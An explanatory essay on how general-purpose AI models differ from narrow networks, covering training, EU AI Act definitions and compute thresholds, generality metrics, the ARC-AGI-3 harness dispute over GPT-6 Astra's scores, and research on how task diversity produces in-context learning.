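# General-purpose AI models and narrow neural networks: where the line lies and whether it can be seen in advance

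## General-purpose models and task-specific networks

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, unlike older programs, which follow rules that people wrote. Some do a single job. AlphaFold 2, which the laboratory DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Others do many jobs, such as GPT-5.5, a language model that OpenAI put on the European market in April 2026. It translates letters, writes software and explains tax rules without needing a separate program for each task.

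A *narrow network* is a neural network trained for one task or one closely bounded domain. A *general-purpose model* is a neural network trained on broad data that can do many different tasks or be adapted to them. These are working definitions. Legislators and researchers have written more exact ones, which do not all draw the line in the same place. Developers make both kinds of network by much the same process.

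### How training works

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result. The network's inputs may represent pixels, amino acids or words, and its outputs are the answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine simple features into faces or objects. The edge detector forms in the weights without an engineer writing it, because detecting edges makes the network's answers more accurate.

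The *loss* is the number that measures how wrong they are, and training consists of lowering it. For a language model the usual loss is the average error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, the error at that point is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. Over a text of N tokens the loss is

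L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

which researchers call cross-entropy, or log-perplexity. After each batch of examples an algorithm called gradient descent works out, for every weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It then moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it: w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower, which training turns according to the error signal. A designer who wants a different kind of network can put a different loss in the same place, for example the distance between the predicted and the true positions of atoms.

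Developers of general-purpose models train them in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, teaches the model to predict a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a *base model*, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. *Finetuning* then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions or, for a model meant for hospitals, a large collection of radiological images.

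*Reinforcement learning* needs no example answers. The training procedure rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones, based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and less from making models bigger. A model's capabilities therefore still depend heavily on what is done after pretraining.

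*Elicitation* means bringing out the abilities of an existing model with careful prompts, worked examples in the prompt, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes more finetuning. It depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which everyday speech blurs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, which is how the units are connected. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The same model can do more in one system than in another, so a poor result may be due to the rest of the system rather than the model.

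### A protein predictor and a language model

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, together with families of related protein sequences. Its designers specified almost everything about the task. The network takes a sequence and outputs a position for each atom, and the main part of the loss compares those positions with the measured ones. The designers also built some geometry into the architecture. They knew what task the network would perform, but they could not tell from its design or training data how accurate it would be on new proteins. To find out, they entered CASP, a blind contest in which the organisers withhold unpublished structures.

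The training data of a frontier language model look different. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top brackets on a standard form, so the true figures could be far higher. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion of them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same brackets for text and images, no audio or video, and languages ranging from Chinese to Breton. No employee of either company has read all of the training data or could list the tasks they contain.

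Designers of a general-purpose model choose its architecture, loss and data mixture, and they deliberately make the data broad. OpenAI, for example, describes a corpus that aims at "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". But predicting the next token does not specify a task the way predicting the positions of atoms does. A network can lower its loss on a page of algebra by doing some of the algebra, and on a detective story by tracking what each character has found out. Trott points out that language models do become sensitive to grammar, plausibility and what a character in a story knows. He adds that researchers have hypotheses but no thorough account of which abilities to expect from this training, or why.

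Developers test their models for skills, but sometimes they can only infer where a skill came from. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the document that reports a model's tests), Anthropic writes that it did not optimise the model for cyber operations and that any such skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The word "likely" suggests that even the company that trained the model was not certain of the skill's source.

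However, developers deliberately train general-purpose models for many of their abilities. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. It also used specialised models to generate examples for reasoning, coding and other chosen purposes, particularly where existing data were scarce. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among its training text. A frontier model thus combines broad training with a good deal of deliberate training on particular tasks. An outsider who finds that a model is good at spreadsheets usually cannot tell whether it was trained for them, so claims that an ability emerged without such training need to be checked against that possibility.

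The protein example is also less clear-cut than it seems. DeepMind decided in advance that AlphaFold 2 would predict protein structure, but biologists have since used networks of that type to predict how proteins interact, find the sites where small molecules bind and design ring-shaped peptides. Bengio and colleagues cite those uses in explaining why they count AlphaFold 3, a successor that also handles molecules other than proteins, as general-purpose AI.

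### "Grown" and "built"

People who work on general-purpose models often say that they grow them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei credits his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah with the phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares this to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly direct the plant's growth but don't determine its exact shape. A developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge during training. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech by another Anthropic co-founder, uses nearly the same words and says that each time developers grow a larger system, they test it and find that it can do more.

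The word is just as popular with people who want AI development stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". Its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 2*, contrasts modern AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". From much the same description, Amodei concludes that the field needs more research into the insides of models, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers have too little control to continue, so the metaphor alone can't settle which conclusion is right.

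The term "grown" distinguishes all trained networks from programs that people write line by line, so it does not separate general-purpose models from narrow networks. Gradient descent, rather than anyone at DeepMind, set the individual weights of AlphaFold 2, a protein predictor, just as it sets those of a language model.

Trott is more useful here because he distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Engineers do not know how particular weights produce particular behaviour, and they often do not know why a language model does things they did not train it to do. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers whose makers train it to emit certain patterns of exhaust, then discover that it can drive. Any large network, including AlphaFold 2, presents the first problem, which is like not knowing what each cog does. The second, being surprised that the machine can drive, arises mostly with general-purpose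 models, because their designers did not fix the task in advance.

Trott's own reservation about the metaphor is that it doesn't convey what is unknown or why. Researchers know what the model trains to predict, how the weights change and, for models whose developers publish them, the value of every weight. In *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, the Brookings Institution argues that lifelike language in general leads people to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers, when people and institutions build, refine and deploy them. "Grown" is open to the same criticism, since it makes it easy to forget that somebody chose the data.

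The metaphor can also make training sound more haphazard than it is. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the result of training as an answer "stumbled over by a simple optimizer" that works by trial and error, but the algorithm calculates a direction for every weight at every step. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) base their reply to the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on this fact. They argue that evolution can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, which forces a close and fairly predictable relationship between training data and behaviour. The three founded Mechanize, a company that automates work with AI. Their argument concerns the motives of future systems, not abilities or the word "grown", but it partly applies here because developers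 have much more control over a model than a gardener has over a bean plant. However, predicting behaviour from data requires knowing what the data contains, which is realistic for an archive of protein structures but hardly so for 10 trillion tokens covering all kinds of subjects.

### Generality, autonomy and skill

Generality is how many different tasks a network can do, skill is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it can act without a person directing each step. Discussions of AI often treat the three as one, partly because the leading companies are trying to increase all of them at once.

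Generality, capability and autonomy can vary separately. Stockfish, a chess engine that uses a small neural network to judge positions, plays better than any human but cannot play draughts. A small chatbot on a phone can summarise an email, translate a menu and write a limerick, so it is general, but it does all of these rather badly. A robot vacuum cleaner works for an hour unsupervised, but it only cleans floors. A language model in a chat window may be able to discuss almost anything and still stop after each reply. Developers can give such a system more autonomy without changing the model's weights by adding what Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, which is software around the model that allows it to plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world outside the chat.

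Even in a general-purpose model, high skill on one task is poor evidence of high skill on another. In 2025, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. They call this uneven profile of abilities "jagged". Researchers disagree about whether it reflects a single general ability or a large collection of separately learned ones.

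Narrow networks can also be harmful. In the same newsletter as his speech, Clark describes an experiment by Microsoft and several partners that needed no general-purpose model. They used protein-design networks, which do nothing outside their field, to produce 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, on the computer only. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders did not catch the variants consistently. Patched versions caught more but still missed some of the most worrying ones.

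Generality makes it uncertain which tasks a model can perform, which raises three questions. The first is where the line between narrow and general lies, if a protein predictor can fall on either side of it. The second is whether developers can foresee that a network will cross the line, and with which abilities, before they spend the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system now costs. The third is whether anyone would notice that a network had crossed it, since prompts, tools and further training all affect what a model does in a test.

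## How the line between narrow and general is defined and measured

Whether AlphaFold 3 is narrow or general depends on the criterion used. Bengio and colleagues call it general-purpose because biologists have found a range of uses for such networks. Under the criterion in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it appears to fall outside the category because it outputs the positions of atoms rather than language, pictures or video.

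Regulators and researchers have used at least five criteria to distinguish general models from narrow ones: a network's intended purpose, the breadth of its training data, the amount of computation used to train it, the range of tasks it can do, and its ability to learn new tasks. A developer can state the purpose, describe the data and estimate the computation before training starts, but can test the range of tasks and the ability to learn new ones only once the network is finished. Predictions of generality made before training therefore have to rely on indirect signs.

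### Intended purpose

The simplest criterion is what the developer built the network to do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it. The developers of a task-specific system start with a task, collect inputs together with the right answers, and train the system to reproduce those answers. The developers of a general-purpose model use self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself, as when the developer hides a word and the model has to predict it. In this account, the most important feature is that nobody trains the model for any specific task beyond that prediction. Billions of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts) and the currently favoured architecture are consequences of this kind of training, or just current practice.

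By this test, a general-purpose model stays general-purpose after finetuning. If a bank finetunes a language model to predict loan defaults, the model's internal representation of language still supports many other tasks. Wang and colleagues concede that some cases are awkward. BERT, an older language model, learned by self-supervision but does not write fluent new text, and some developers use self-supervision to build systems for a single task.

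Defining generality by purpose is difficult because the same use can be described broadly or narrowly. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be called "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". If its use is called "social media", the model looks very general, but small programs that encrypt messages or convert data into a standard format then look even more general. If its use is called "next-token prediction", the model has exactly one purpose. The same problem applies to AlphaFold 2, whose purpose could be described as the single task of "predicting protein structure" or as the dozens of tasks in "structural biology".

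El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which are roughly the functions in its programming interface. A developer can list these in advance. But a chatbot's interface may have a single function that accepts and returns text, which makes the number of tasks ambiguous again. They acknowledge that some functions are more general than others and that their definition isn't fully rigorous.

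Their count also describes the product more than the network. Suppose a company puts a large language model behind a website that only translates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call the website's system specialised, while Wang and colleagues would call the model inside it general-purpose. Both labels are defensible because they apply to different things. But the model is more relevant to what a network might turn out to be able to do, because the website's owner has restricted access to the model's abilities without removing them from the weights.

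### Breadth of training data

A developer can examine the training data before training, and broad data is some evidence that the model will be general. The European Commission gives the example of a language model trained on text from the internet and other sources, and treats the wide range of that text as an indication of generality, in addition to the amount of computation used.

There is no agreed unit for the breadth of training data. Token counts measure only its amount, and a weather model can train on an enormous archive that contains only weather. Variety of subject matter is not enough either, because a speech transcription network may train on sermons, football commentary and tax advice in many languages and still learn only to turn sound into text. A count of the different tasks that the data require a network to do would help, but nobody can supply one for a frontier model.

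### Training compute and the EU's criterion

Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different downstream systems. The definition treats self-supervision on a large amount of data as typical but not required, and it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It is nearly circular, since it explains "general-purpose" by "generality". The European Commission acknowledges that the definition gives companies no specific criteria to apply, and considers it infeasible to list the tasks that a model must be able to do.

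In July 2025 the European Commission published an indicative criterion for general-purpose models. A model meets it if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language, as text (including code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Training compute combines the size of the network and the amount of data in one number. The usual estimate for a language model is

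compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can do this sum on the day the training run is planned. The output requirement is there because, as the European Commission argues, language lets a model reason, hold knowledge and communicate, which gives it a broader set of abilities than any other kind of output would. Image and video generators qualify on the weaker ground that their output is flexible.

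A model that meets the criterion is presumed to be general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that falls short may still be general-purpose if it shows significant generality, and AlphaFold 3 could in principle qualify this way. The guidelines illustrate the presumption with ten hypothetical models, and the final classifications below assume that the specialised ones can do only what their developers trained them for.

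| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | By compute and output alone | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, broad text | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Probably general-purpose |
| Language model, few abilities | 10²² | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Speech from text | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
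| Sharpening images | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Filling gaps in images | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Sound effects | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

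In six of the ten cases, classifying the model by compute and output gives the wrong result, and the guidelines go by what the model can do instead. The Commission presumably chose hard cases, so this isn't an error rate for models in general. The cases do show that the classification depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, and that compute is a proxy for that range until it has been tested. Two of the cases are also odd, because the criterion covers models that turn text into images, yet the guidelines treat a network that sharpens existing images as meeting it.

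Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, lists the draft threshold as 10²² FLOP. The European Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original reference models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but that universities and non-profits had trained those for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. The Commission thus raised the threshold tenfold because of who trains small models, not because anyone had found that models between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP lack generality. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the eight reference models in the final text range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so at least one is below the threshold.

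Compute has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training a model. The AI Act presumes that models above a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which can be well before the model exists. The company may then argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but it will struggle to prove this before it finishes training the model.

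The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says that it may use benchmarks in future. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators choose compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, that both are poor proxies for the harm an application might do, and that rules should apply to uses instead. A regulator could accept this argument about harm and still want to know which models are general. Some researchers would replace compute with loss, which at least reflects what a model has learned and not just how much compute its training used.

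### Range of tasks

Testing a model on many tasks is the most direct way to find out whether it is general. Evaluators have a well-established method for task-specific systems. They run the system on data set aside for testing, with known answers, and compute its accuracy on the task it was built for. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such obvious task to test. Evaluators instead test broad capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, usually with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are often only loosely related to the work people give the model.

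Someone therefore has to choose which capabilities to assess. Sun and colleagues describe a framework by Burden and colleagues (2025) that classifies models under the AI Act by four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. These groups are more specific than "a wide range of distinct tasks", but someone still has to decide how well a model must do in each.

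Generality may be better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems by skill, in six levels from no AI to superhuman, and by generality, which it divides only into narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality too, on a scale from systems that do a single task to systems that could do the full range of human tasks. It has separate scales for autonomy, for how much effect a system can have on its surroundings, and for how complex its goals are.

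AlphaFold 3 is easy to place on a graded scale. It does more than a chess engine and far less than a language model, and nobody has to classify it as simply narrow or general. But a regulator who adopted the scale would still have to pick the level at which companies must file paperwork, and companies just above that level would argue about it much as they now argue about the 10²³ FLOP threshold.

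### Measuring generality separately from capability

Grades of this kind rest on judgement. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a way to calculate generality instead. They sort test tasks by difficulty, h, and record ψ(h), the share of tasks at each difficulty that a system solves. The curve of ψ usually starts near 1 for easy tasks and falls towards 0 for hard ones. A fully general system, in their sense, solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, so its curve drops straight from 1 to 0 at that point. A specialised system fails some easy tasks and solves some very hard ones, so its curve falls gradually.

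Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The spread measures how gradually the curve falls, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √( 2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

Γ = 1 / S

S is easier to interpret if we suppose that a system succeeds in each subject up to a certain difficulty and then fails. Ψ is then the average of those breaking points and S is their standard deviation, so generality is high when the system fails at about the same difficulty in every subject.

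A hypothetical exam has 100 questions, one for each of ten subjects at each of ten difficulty levels. The first level covers difficulties from 0 to 1, the second from 1 to 2, and so on. Two hypothetical systems each answer 50 questions correctly.

The specialist answers every question in five subjects and none in the other five. It solves half the questions at every level, so ψ = 0.5 throughout.

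Ψ = 0.5 × 10 = 5

∫ h·ψ(h) dh = 0.5 × 50 = 25

S = √(50 − 25) = 5, so Γ = 0.2

The generalist answers everything in the first four levels, half the questions in the next two levels, and nothing harder.

Ψ = 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

∫ h·ψ(h) dh = 8 + 5 = 13

S = √(26 − 25) = 1, so Γ = 1

The specialist and the generalist have the same capability, but the generalist is five times as general. The breaking points give the same result. The specialist's are 0 in five subjects and 10 in the others, while the generalist's are 4 and 6. A single average score does not show this difference.

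The figures depend heavily on the exam, though. If the examiners add ten harder levels and the specialist still answers everything in its five subjects, its capability doubles to 10 and its generality halves to 0.1, even though the system hasn't changed. If the exam covers only those five subjects, the specialist answers everything, so S falls to 0 and the system counts as perfectly general. Stockfish, the chess engine, likewise counts as general on an exam of chess problems.

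Someone also has to rate each task's difficulty, and the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. If examiners base the ratings on human performance, a model with the jagged profile that Bengio and colleagues describe will fail some easy tasks while solving hard ones, and so look specialised. Once people agree on the tasks and their difficulty, the formula allows a precise comparison, but only of systems they can already test.

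### Learning new tasks

Another weakness of any list of tasks is that a developer can train a model on them. One response is to test whether a model can learn something it cannot have practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of such tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and reach it.

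The foundation tested about 500 members of the public on the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model's score depends on how its own number of actions compares with that baseline. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score at 48% on the public games.

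Language models did very badly at first. GPT-5.5 is general-purpose by any of the criteria above, but it scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the main, partly secret set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*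 points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best score in the Standard harness, which it reached at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had argued against the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

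Learning a game depends on remembering what one has tried and why, so 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can do, but the Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies. Mixing scores from the two harnesses was a common mistake. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the same two figures side by side in its results table, with a footnote about the harness. On the Standard harness alone, Astra still improved on its predecessor by 55 points, a very large gain.

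In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim there to have built AGI. However, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived.

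ARC Prize did not agree. It called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more complex and open-ended. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators say Astra's scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", but that charge does not appear in ARC Prize's analysis.

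Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that he expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, as it does in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

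The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, found Astra impressive. Its notes on the games contained compact symbolic descriptions of objects and rules, of the kind he has argued for years that AI needs. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of that ability the key open question and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He responds more sharply to Huang in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), complaining of a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and arguing that Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition of AGI.

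Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people do. With the adapter, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

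## How training on many tasks produces general methods

A model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means learning a new task from examples or experience in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to it in 2020 because it could translate sentences or unscramble anagrams after a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

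This has two possible explanations. The task, or something close to it, may have been in the model's training data, so that the examples only show which stored task to use. Or the model may have learned a method that also works on tasks that weren't in the data. A complete list of the tasks in the data would tell us what the model can do if the first explanation is right, but would be incomplete if the second is, making abilities much harder to foresee. No developer has such a list for a language model, so researchers have studied the question using a problem small enough that they can control every task.

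### Storing tasks or learning a method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is another list of eight numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus some random noise:

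y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² = 0.25

The network sees up to 16 input-output pairs from the same task and has to predict each output before seeing it. It never sees w. Before training, the researchers drew M hidden lists at random from a normal distribution, and they used only those M tasks throughout training, with fresh inputs and noise each time. M is the *task diversity* of the training data. The researchers then tested the network on new hidden lists from the same distribution.

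The advantage of this problem is that mathematics gives the best possible strategy under each explanation. If the hidden list must be one of the M training tasks, the best strategy is to average the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, and "the memorising estimator" is a fair description of it. If the hidden list could be any draw from the normal distribution, the best strategy is ridge regression:

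ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula calculates its estimate from the examples alone, without any stored tasks. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which limits the effect of noise when there are few examples.

The difference is easy to see with one hidden number instead of eight. Suppose the training data contained only two tasks, w = −1 and w = 2, and the network is then given a new one, w = 1. The prompt gives two examples with zero noise: x = 1 with y = 1, and x = 2 with y = 2. The next input is x = 3, so the right answer is 3.

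Squared error of the stored task w = −1: (1 + 1)² + (2 + 2)² = 20, so its weight is proportional to e⁻⁴⁰

Squared error of the stored task w = 2: (1 − 2)² + (2 − 4)² = 5, so its weight is proportional to e⁻¹⁰

Memorising estimate: ŵ ≈ 2, which predicts 6

Ridge estimate: ŵ = (1·1 + 2·2) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 0.95, which predicts about 2.86

The memorising estimator converges on the nearer stored task, and more examples only increase the probability it assigns to that wrong answer. But if the task had been w = 2, one of the two training tasks, it would have correctly predicted 6, while ridge regression would have predicted 5.71. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, and training minimises loss only on those tasks. One would therefore expect every network to memorise.

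With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising estimator, performing excellently on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. For the main network, the effect of further training changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Training on more sequences per task made the network more like the memorising estimator below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the network also solved new tasks about as well as possible, even though its loss on the training tasks was higher than it needed to be. It had ample opportunity to memorise the training tasks, since a standard run had 128 million sequences and, with 2¹⁵ tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times.

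The network's error on new tasks fell smoothly as M grew. Raventós and colleagues infer that the drop would become abrupt only as the amount of training on each task approached infinity.

Two results count against the possibility that the network was still memorising, with so many stored tasks that one was always close enough to a new task. When the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list from 8 to 16 and again to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, to roughly 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the list's length. The network also outperformed an improved memorising estimator that blurs each stored task into a small cloud, even when the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

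Larger networks needed more training tasks before a general method took over, plausibly because they have more room to store individual tasks. A small network, with four layers instead of eight, had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers to it raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Below the threshold, more data from the same tasks made the network worse at new ones.

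### Why the general method can win

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same change in three problems. The first is again regression, the second is sorting items into two classes, and the third is predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, given a sequence of earlier draws. In the urn problem, a memorising network works out which of its training urns the balls probably came from, while a generalising network just counts the balls of each type.

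Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising method has the lower loss, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex with each task added. The counting method stays the same size however many urns there are. If training favours simple solutions, which is a common assumption about gradient descent, then a network will prefer memorising only when

(loss saved by memorising) × (weight of the evidence so far) > (extra complexity of memorising)

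This is a simplified version of the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues. They report that the full version, with three fitted numbers, predicts the network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training without any information about its weights.

The left side of the inequality grows as training goes on, so at intermediate levels of diversity the networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorising. The time before this switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Whether such a network is general can thus depend on when the developer stops training. Taken literally, the account implies that networks should eventually memorise at any finite diversity. Raventós and colleagues had looked for such a relapse by training small networks for four times as long. They found none above the threshold, though one might have appeared in a longer run.

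*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) may reconcile these results. It finds two thresholds in the number of training tasks. The lower one arises because each additional task slows down memorising, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of tasks. The upper one probably arises because the network lacks the capacity to represent so many tasks and retrieve the right one. Between the two thresholds, a network could generalise for a while and then memorise. Above the upper one, it could not memorise all the tasks however long it trained.

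There are also proofs for simplified networks. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu and Letey (2024) give an exact solution for a simplified transformer that does regression, and find a sharp transition from memorising to generalising. In their analysis the number of tasks grows in proportion to the length of the hidden list, which fits the doubling in the earlier experiments. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the theory to a nonlinear problem. In its experiments, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts narrowed the gap between performance on trained and new tasks. A learner with fixed internal features became less accurate on the trained tasks, while one that could form its own features mostly just improved on the new ones.

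*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows the loss on training data and on test data as a model trains. The training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of tasks, but the test loss rises if there are few tasks and falls if there are many. A developer who wants to predict whether a model will become general therefore needs to measure its loss on held-out tasks as well as on the training data.

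### From regression to language

A network that has passed the threshold can solve any regression problem with eight hidden numbers, but nothing else. It is still a narrow network by the usual definitions, even if one counts its training data as 32,768 tasks. The experiments show how variety produces a general method within one family of tasks, but not that a network will solve problems outside that family.

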